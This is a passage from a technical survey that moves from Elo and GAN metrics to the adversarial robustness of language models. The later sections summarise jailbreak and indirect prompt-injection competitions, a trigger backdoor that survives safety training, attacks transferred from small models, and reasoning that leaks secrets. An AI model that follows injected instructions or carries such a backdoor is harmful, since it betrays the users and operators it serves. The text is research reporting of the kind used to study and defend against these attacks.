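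Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's progress in Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses. On this scale, AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish without losing.

Even on a fixed test set, loss can fail to track playing strength. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) measured the loss of fully trained AlphaZero agents of different sizes on Connect Four, which a program can solve perfectly. The test positions came from random games, and the solver supplied the correct results and best moves. Larger agents were much stronger players, but their loss on the results barely changed with size, first falling slightly and then rising. Their loss on the moves did fall with size but stayed far from its minimum, and the smaller agents did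 worse on it than a uniform guess over the legal moves.

The choice of positions is probably part of the reason, since competent players rarely reach the positions that random play produces. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), a later study, ranked positions by how often they came up in play and found that larger Connect Four agents did have clearly lower loss on the solver's results. As with language models, the loss depends heavily on the test material. An AlphaZero agent also searches before it moves, and the search can correct many of the network's errors.

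### Two networks with opposite goals

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method in 2014 with a single objective for both:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\ln(1 - D(x))]$$

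The discriminator is trained to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. If the generator matches the real data exactly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, and $V$ is $-\ln 4$, or about −1.39. But a discriminator that has learned nothing might do the same, and then $V$ is also −1.39, however bad the generated images are.

The generator's loss is just as ambiguous. Developers often train the generator to reduce $-\ln D(x)$ on its images. If the discriminator gives those images a 0.5 probability of being real, the generator's loss is 0.69. If the discriminator improves and gives the same images a probability of 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30, even though the generator hasn't changed.

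The two losses also don't have to converge. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) give a simple example in which one player adjusts $x$ to reduce $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to reduce $-xy$. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but gradient descent circles around it. They concluded that GANs "lack an objective function" for comparing models, and asked people to tell generated images from real ones. For handwritten digits, people were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. People became much better at spotting fakes when they got feedback on their mistakes, so the score depended on the judges as well as the generator.

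Salimans and colleagues also proposed the Inception score, which rates generated images using a fixed image classifier. The score is high if the classifier confidently recognizes an object in each image and the objects vary across images. If the images show ten equally common and perfectly recognizable kinds of object, the score is 10, and if they show only one kind, it is 1. A generator that keeps repeating one good picture of each of the ten kinds also scores 10. The Fréchet Inception Distance, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares the classifier's internal signals on generated and real images and became a standard measure.

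To find a better loss, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, started from a flaw in the original objective: the divergence behind it has the same value for any two sets of images that don't overlap, however far apart they are. They replaced it with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which shrinks steadily as the two get closer. In their experiments, the new loss fell as the images improved. But *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that in the versions that produce good images, the loss approximates that distance poorly. If so, the loss curve can still be useful, but the original theory doesn't explain why.

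One measure from game theory is how far each network is from its best response to the other. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) uses this "duality gap", which is $V$ when the current generator faces the best possible discriminator minus $V$ when the current discriminator faces the best possible generator. In tests on simple data, the gap went to zero when training succeeded. But the best opponents have to be estimated, and *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) showed that errors in those estimates limit what the gap can detect.

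Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, saved 20 versions of the generator and discriminator during training, had them play each other, and rated them with a system like those used in chess. The ratings rose during training, in line with a classifier-based score. They were more useful on hand-drawn apples, for which no suitable classifier existed. The skill rating kept rising as the drawings got better, while the Fréchet distance stopped improving before the drawings did, and a classifier trained on house numbers gave its highest score to the untrained generator.

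### Elo against compute

If players $i$ and $j$ have Elo ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the expected score of player $i$ (with a draw worth half a win) is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points implies an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 implies 91%. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out that a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is equivalent to a power law in playing strength. Let a player's strength be $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$, where $r$ is its Elo rating, so that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. If Elo rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute raised to the power $b/400$.

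*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found such a line for Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played 1,024 matches between each pair of saved versions. Between random and perfect play, the best models gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Jones summarizes this as an agent with twice its opponent's compute winning about two thirds of the time. The fitted slope implies 70%, while exactly two thirds would need a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase.

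The expected win rate would also be two thirds if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with more compute giving a player more strategies to choose from, but he says the match may be a coincidence.

His curves from small boards also predicted results on larger ones, where the game is harder. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Pretraining scaling laws have no equivalent, since nobody can make natural text harder by a known amount.

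Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters. This is about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute would score about 59%. When compute was plentiful, strength grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Together, the compute and parameter exponents correctly predicted how the best model size grew with compute. Strength fell below these trends only as the agents approached perfect play.

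It is unclear why Hex has more than twice the slope. The games differ, and Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

### Measuring performance in compute

Many RL tasks have no opponent and only a score, which may rise unevenly even if the agent learns steadily. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

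They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in a given family can reach that score. Suppose the cheapest model that averages 10 points needs $10^{15}$ operations and the cheapest that averages 15 needs $1.2 \times 10^{15}$. The second score is 50% higher, but the intrinsic performance is only 20% higher. On this measure, the learning curves became regular enough to fit

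$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\mu}} + \frac{b}{E^{\nu}}$$

where $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ the number of parameters and $E$ the number of interactions with the game. The other symbols are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues used nearly the same formula for language models, with loss in place of $1/I^{\beta}$.

By definition, the most efficient model at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its compute. Its smooth growth therefore follows from the definition, and the empirical finding is how model size and experience combine to determine intrinsic performance. The definition also means that the measure cannot forecast scores beyond those already reached. An efficient model with ten times the compute of any existing one will have ten times the intrinsic performance, but nobody can convert that into a score until someone trains such a model.

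Hilton and colleagues could link it to a meaningful quantity in two cases. In the easy version of CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, ten times the compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by a factor of 2.5, for example from 1 failure per 10 successes to 1 per 25. In the two-player game Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo followed roughly the same law, although the fit was worse at high ratings, where they suspect the models were approaching a maximum rating.

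### When larger players get worse

Neumann and Gros (2024) studied two board games, Oware and Checkers, in which Elo rose with model size up to a point and then fell. They propose an explanation based on Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common position in play appears roughly $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. AlphaZero agents had the lowest loss on the most common positions. This helps them in Connect Four because the most common positions there are openings, and good openings matter.

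Oware and Checkers are different because players keep removing pieces. Games start from one position, branch out, and then converge on a fairly small set of nearly empty boards. Many of the most common positions are therefore endings, which are easy to solve by search. The larger Oware agents had lower loss than smaller ones on these endings but higher loss on the openings. As the largest agent trained, its loss on openings fell at first and later rose. Its average loss fell throughout, so the average did not show that the agent was getting worse at openings.

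Neumann and Gros suspect that the forgetting happens because some training targets change during training. The value of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game hardly depends on who is playing, so its target stays about the same. They haven't confirmed this explanation. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in Checkers. In 2022, they had blamed the way the program encoded the Oware board.

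### Elo without an opponent

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which four Google DeepMind researchers published in October 2026, applies Elo ratings to single-player games. The researchers used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. Every trained agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win. They computed the ratings from these simulated contests and set the rating of a randomly moving agent to zero.

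Elo avoids the problem with StarPilot's uneven scoring because it uses only the order of the two scores on each level. Doubling the bonus for finishing would change an agent's average score, but would affect Elo only on levels where it reversed that order.

The team first worked out how the best batch size and learning rate depended on compute. They then trained models of several sizes at budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations and fitted a straight line to the best Elo at each budget. The slope was 241 points per tenfold increase in compute for StarPilot and 224 for Craftax. A 241-point lead implies that an agent with ten times the compute should get the higher score on about 80% of StarPilot levels.

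The table compares the line with what happened at larger budgets:

| Game | Compute (operations) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | $10^{18}$ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | $10^{19}$ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | $10^{18}$ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | $10^{19}$ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At $10^{19}$ operations, a hundred times the largest budget used for the fit, both predictions were about 80 points too high, which corresponds to a win rate of 61% instead of 50%. Predictions from the average score were much worse. A straight line fitted StarPilot's average scores well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the existing data. The comparison may slightly understate how well the average score can predict, since a more flexible curve, such as ScaleRL's sigmoid, might have done better.

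The Craftax line may also be starting to bend. Between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, agents of the size recommended by the team's formula gained about 210 points in StarPilot but only about 123 in Craftax, little more than half the predicted 224. The larger Craftax run still reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

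The best model size usually grew with compute, but in Craftax it shrank over one range of compute. The larger of two models was better at $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller one at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger one again at $10^{15}$. The team traces this to a rule of the game. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the way to the next, but on the first level the way is already open. Agents first learned to fight, which was easier, and then learned to find the dungeon entrance and stopped fighting. Since the new skill replaced the old one, it needed little extra capacity, and the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

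In pretraining, by contrast, a model has to fit more and more text, and the objective never rewards it for giving up what it has learned. The DeepMind researchers conclude that arbitrary RL environments need not have scaling laws. Their explanation for Craftax is a conjecture, though the agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon support it, and the overall trend held despite the reversal. Still, if one rule about a door can reverse the trend in the best model size over a tenfold range of compute, other rules could do so at any scale, and small experiments wouldn't reveal it in advance. The team also tested only one learning algorithm, and a different one might scale differently in the same game.

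### What Elo leaves out

Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating leaves all the predicted results unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to a chosen zero. Jones set perfect play at zero, a rating his Hex agents could approach but not exceed. The DeepMind team set random play at zero, so a rating measures how much an agent has improved on random play but not how much it could still improve. Perfect play can't serve as the zero for most interesting tasks, because they have no known perfect player.

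Slopes are also hard to compare between games because luck and frequent draws pull win rates towards 50%, so a large difference in skill can produce a small difference in Elo. Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. Hex's steeper slope therefore doesn't show that extra compute improves skill more in Hex than in Connect Four.

Elo ratings also don't reflect how much an agent wins by. An agent that beats its rival on 80% of levels gets the same rating lead whether it wins by one point or a thousand, and the rating doesn't show whether it fails disastrously on the other 20%. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that Elo may be less informative where the reward itself has an important meaning. For example, a hospital that wanted to know how often a system gives the wrong dose would learn little from knowing that it usually does better than last year's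 version.

Finally, ratings are relative to a particular pool of players. The Elo formula assumes that skill lies on a single scale, which fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% win rate for matches that one player wins 90% of the time. Ratings earned among players who learned similar strategies also may not carry over to an opponent with a different one.

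Neumann and Gros (2022) checked for this by rating their Connect Four agents only against weakened versions of the perfect solver. The exponent for model size was almost the same, which is good evidence that the trend wasn't a product of the original pool. They weakened the solver because some agents never won a game against the perfect version and would have been rated minus infinity. But the check covered only opponents that play like the solver, with varying amounts of error. It did not include an opponent trained to find an agent's weaknesses, which could beat a highly rated player without being good at the game.

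## Does lower loss make a model harder to attack?

Lower loss doesn't reliably make a model harder to attack. Loss is an average over ordinary text, while an attacker looks for the few inputs on which a model fails. Similarly, an opponent trained to exploit a game-playing agent can beat it despite the agent's high rating. Larger language models usually have lower loss, but they resist attacks better only on some tasks. Training a model on examples of attacks improves its resistance more reliably than making it larger, and larger models need fewer of these examples.

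### Average and worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, $\ell$ is the model's loss on that pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, contrast this with the objective of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs:

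$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\ \ell(t(x),y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of allowed changes that don't affect the correct output, such as slightly altering a photograph's pixels. The formula takes the most damaging change to each input, then averages over the inputs.

In an earlier example, a failure that added 10 nats to the loss in one case out of a million added only 0.00001 nats to the average. Suppose those million cases are the allowed versions of a single input, and every input has one such bad version. The failure then raises the worst-case loss by the full 10 nats, enough to lower the probability of a correct token from 0.9 to 0.00004. An attacker who tried the versions in random order would find the bad one after about 500,000 attempts on average, and a guided search could find it much sooner. If better training removed the failure from nine inputs in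 ten, the average loss would fall by only 0.000009 nats, and the remaining inputs would be as easy to attack as before.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, which made them give a hostile reply when the prompt contained a trigger. Safety training on prompts without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes. When half the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor.

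Worst-case loss is also much harder to measure than average loss. Nobody can check every allowed change, so researchers run an attack and record the resulting loss. This gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger attack might raise the loss further. Zaremba and colleagues point out that for language models, developers don't know the set $\mathcal{T}$ in advance. They train against known attacks, and attackers then discover new ones.

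### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Much of the early work on worst-case loss used image classifiers. The usual test lets an attacker change every pixel by a small amount, and robust error is the share of test images that the classifier then gets wrong.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that too much adversarial training could increase robust error, the error rate on test images altered to fool the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, robust error fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Worst-case loss kept falling on the training images while it rose on the test images, a pattern they call "robust overfitting".

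Ordinary classifiers rarely get worse with longer training, and researchers had got used to training for as long as possible. Some apparent progress in robustness depended on when training stopped. The basic method, stopped early, had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for a newer method, which had also relied on an early checkpoint. Even when a model is trained directly on worst-case loss, a low training loss doesn't reliably show that the model is robust, so the developer still has to test it by attacking it on held-out images.

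*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats robust overfitting as a problem, and a more severe one when the attacker is allowed to change the pixels more.

Making a classifier robust to attack also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 75.3% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. The ordinary models' figures come from separate publications, so other differences in training may explain some of this gap. Still, a developer who picked the classifier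 with the best average performance on unaltered images would pass over all the robust ones.

Image models become somewhat harder to attack as the models and their training data grow. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models and found that ten times the data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average and ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

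### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which first appeared in 2024, is the most thorough study of size and robustness in language models. For the 2025 version, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion, to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. All the Pythia models learned from the same pretraining text, so the larger ones should have lower loss, but the study compares models by size, not loss.

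The team measured attack success rate, which for these tasks is the share of examples the model classifies correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it. On movie reviews, the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. On spam, the rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of the spam examples correctly without attacks, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences in robustness.

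The effect of attack compute was much more regular. Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more compute, for every model size and kind of attack, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. This relationship between attack compute and success is the closest thing to a scaling law in the study.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more per example, but they needed more compute overall because each round takes more compute in a larger model.

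Larger models transferred this robustness better to a modified version of the attack they had trained on. But when Howe and colleagues changed the attack further, no model of any size resisted it well.

### When attacker and defender both scale

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam examples after different amounts of adversarial training. When the attacker's compute is plotted against the compute used for adversarial training on logarithmic axes, the points for each model lie near a line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the adversarial training compute would force the attacker to use only about 1.4 times as much compute as before. So at any fixed model size, the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. The defender does even worse against a kind of attack that was not included in training.

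A larger model helps the defender because the whole line shifts towards higher attack compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this continues. I would treat that as a possibility to test, because it extrapolates from a trend in one family of small classifiers. Part of the shift occurs because every attempt involves running the target model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. In the Qwen2.5 family, attackers needed about the same number of steps at every size.

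### How the cost of robustness grows

Canale used the public data from these experiments to study how much adversarial training a model needs before attacks succeed no more than 10% of the time. He registered the analysis before looking at any outcomes. It covers four tasks and eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. He counted a model as reaching the target only if it still met the target at the next checkpoint and its accuracy on ordinary inputs had stayed within two percentage points of where it started.

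On spam, the main task, the adversarial training compute needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. Because every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, pretraining compute grows faster, in proportion to $N$. Adversarial training therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

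| Task | Sizes included | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Movie reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing word lengths | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

An exponent below 1 means that the required resources grow more slowly than the model. By Canale's rule, which uses wider intervals to allow for several analyses at once, the exponent was below 1 for the first three tasks, and the result for word lengths was undecided. The registered code calculated the wider intervals only for the main analysis, so Canale calculated the others afterwards with the same functions, which was the only deviation from the registered plan.

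The training recipe is a bigger concern. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe's team trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the attacks used in training more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated the compute that small models need to become robust, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but fitting only those models gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be useful.

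The attacker has the same number of steps at every model size, so the result is consistent with the attacker having the advantage when both sides scale. The exponent applies only to training methods that reach the target. Models trained against a weaker attack didn't reach it at any size, so there was no exponent to measure.

### Measuring robustness in compute

An attack success rate means little unless the attacker's effort is also known. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, attacks on both have a success rate of 100%. The paper also cites 2025 work in which attacks adapted to the defense got past twelve recent defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported attack success rates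 near zero.

Their alternative borrows from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper models, and record the average per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. A higher number means a more robust model. Developers could convert this number into money or electricity use.

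Ehghaghi and colleagues used this measure to track one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through training. The stages after SFT are direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL with checked answers. The first three columns of figures give the compute needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations. "Never" means the attack didn't reach 50% within ten attempts.

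| Stage | Gradient-based attack | Iterative refinement | Templates | Template success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 | 100% |
| After SFT | never | never | 52 | 50% |
| After DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 | 67% |
| After RL | 504 | 72 | 26 | 90% |

The base model's low figures are expected because it has never learned to refuse. The model was most robust after SFT, and each later stage made it easier to attack. For the RL stage, only the change under template attacks is clearly larger than the margin of error. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but they didn't test this, and the figures come from a single training pipeline. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that RL preserves robustness because it improves reasoning.

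The team also compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The compute needed for the gradient-based attack rose twentyfold, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations. Most of this increase would have occurred even if both models had been broken after the same number of attempts, because the larger one takes about 15 times as much compute to run. The success rate within ten attempts is more informative about robustness, and it fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient-based attack but only from 99% to 94% for templates. An attacker can also avoid some of the compute a large model requires by preparing the attack on a small one. Attacks prepared on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 15% of the time against a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

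RL aimed at safety made Qwen3-4B more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Iterative refinement succeeded 75% of the time against the safety-trained version, compared with 98% against the original, but the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the gradient-based attacks were too different from the natural-language prompts used in the safety training for the training to help. Protection also varied by subject, and the hardest category of harmful request took the attacker about five times as much effort as the easiest.

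### Capability and robustness in leading models

Developers of leading models rarely publish pretraining losses, so researchers compare these models by benchmark scores or size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness.

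The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from the same competition. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute thinks how much effort a company puts into its defenses matters most. In its own tests of two systems released six months apart, experts took 10 minutes to find a general way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for the second. These safeguards can include separate models that monitor the conversation, so the improvement may not have come from the language model itself.

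Results from 2026 are similar. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a second competition, in which attackers hid instructions in material that the models read while working (indirect prompt injection). Attack success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on model family and training method than on raw capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of attack, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

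A low attack success rate isn't always evidence of robustness. A weak model may be unable to follow the attacker's instructions. In the *INFUSE* results, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. Simple correlations between capability and robustness, whether positive or negative, are therefore hard to interpret. Howe and colleagues partly avoided the problem by counting only examples that the model had got right before the attack.

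### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models can use more compute on an answer without further training. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In some tests, the models had to solve mathematics problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. In others, they had to answer questions using a web page containing misleading instructions. More reasoning usually lowered the attacker's success rate, often to nearly zero, even though the models had no adversarial training for these tasks. In a few cases, a little extra reasoning made attacks more successful at first, perhaps because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

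These tasks had clear rules. Longer reasoning was much less useful when the attacker asked for help with something harmful, because an automated attacker could often word the request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and reasoning can't identify the right decision if the rules don't determine it.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 12 open models. With a reasoning limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 100, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35%, and its success rate at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned. In the 2025 competition, where people could adapt their attacks, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly, and more reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

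Models are harder to defend against attacks that use images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that when OpenAI tested a version of o1 that could read images, attacks still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning, down from 46%. They propose that extra compute helps only if the model can already make some sense of attacked inputs. In their experiments, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which longer reasoning helped considerably.

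In one measurement, they computed next-token loss on the text that the attacker wanted the model to write, so a higher loss meant a safer model. They then told each model to ignore any text in the image. Late in the attack, this instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most adversarial training, and from 7.0 to 7.2 for one with less. For a model with none, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. A validation set measures only a model's loss on ordinary text, which is a separate property from its loss on the attacker's text.

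Longer reasoning can also create a weakness if an attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether a model's reasoning contained the attacker's instructions or secret information. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the pass@k formula gives a 1% chance of at least one leak in 100 tokens and an 80% chance in 16,000.

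How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret key is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a model that mentions an injected instruction and then ignores it may have done no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, because many models now use tools while they reason, so they can act on an injected instruction before they answer.

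## What happens to forecasts and safety rules that rest on loss?

A forecast based on loss depends on a way to convert loss into ability, and a safety rule based on loss works only if dangerous models have lower losses than safe ones. RL weakens both connections. The most ambitious forecast of this kind still holds, but only as a loose upper limit on the compute that advanced AI could require. Estimates of progress based on loss omit the gains from RL. Anthropic included a measure of this kind in its safety policy in 2024 but has since replaced it with broader judgments about capability.

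### From loss to a limit on compute

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), of the research organization Epoch (now Epoch AI), proposed a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. They argue that if an expert judge can't tell a model's long documents, such as scientific papers, from human ones, the model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates, because the judge would notice any weakness.

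A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, and subtracting the floor $E$ leaves the KL divergence from human text to the model. The next step turns this divergence into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely every token is under both the human source and the model. The judge starts undecided, reads one token at a time, and stops when 90% sure. On human text, each token moves the logarithm of the judge's odds towards the right answer by the KL divergence, on average. The expected number of tokens before the judge stops is

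$$k \approx \frac{0.8 \ln 9}{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1.76}{\text{KL}}$$

where 9 is the odds at 90% confidence, and 0.8 allows for the one case in ten in which the judge stops at the wrong answer. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla is about 0.25 nats per token above the floor, so the ideal judge needs only seven tokens.

Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human needs a constant multiple of the tokens an ideal judge needs, and they call this multiple the slowdown. With a slowdown of 50, a human would need about 350 tokens to recognize Chinchilla.

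A forecaster works backwards from the length of a task to the compute needed. For a 10,000-token scientific paper and a slowdown of 50, the judge will need the whole paper, on average, if the KL divergence is about 0.009 nats per token. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, so reaching 0.009 takes roughly $10^{33}$ operations, or two billion times what Chinchilla used.

This is an upper limit because a model can be competent without resembling a human. For example, a Go program can play superbly in a style no person would use. Training a model to imitate experts is therefore one way to give it their abilities, but possibly a very inefficient one.

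The result depends heavily on the slowdown and the length. Nobody had measured either, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch's staff. The middle 70% of their distribution runs from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. Combining the most favorable ends of these ranges gives about $10^{25}$ operations, and the least favorable ends give about $10^{45}$, a difference of about 20 orders of magnitude. They had criticized an earlier forecast, based on comparisons with biology, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

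They proposed ways to narrow the range. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, which would measure the slowdown. Forecasters could also apply the method to chess and Go and compare its estimates with the compute those games actually took.

### Is the floor really the entropy of text?

Critics objected that $E$ is only the loss that one kind of model approaches on one corpus, which needn't equal the entropy of human writing. Barnett agreed that the two could differ, but replied that $E$ should match the entropy if the class of models is broad enough, and that the method is therefore sound in principle. He also accepted that practical limits, such as how much text a model can read at once, might keep the loss of real models above the entropy.

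The reply is a better defense of the idea than of the numbers. If the true entropy is 0.05 nats below $E$, the KL divergence never falls below 0.05, however much compute a developer uses. The ideal judge then always succeeds within about 35 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 succeeds within about 1,760. No amount of compute would produce a convincing 10,000-token paper, so the method would give no upper limit.

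An error of 0.05 nats is quite possible. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, their estimate of $E$ was 0.13 nats higher than Hoffmann's. Their constants lower the estimated compute for the 10,000-token paper from about $10^{33}$ operations to about $6 \times 10^{30}$, a factor of roughly 200.

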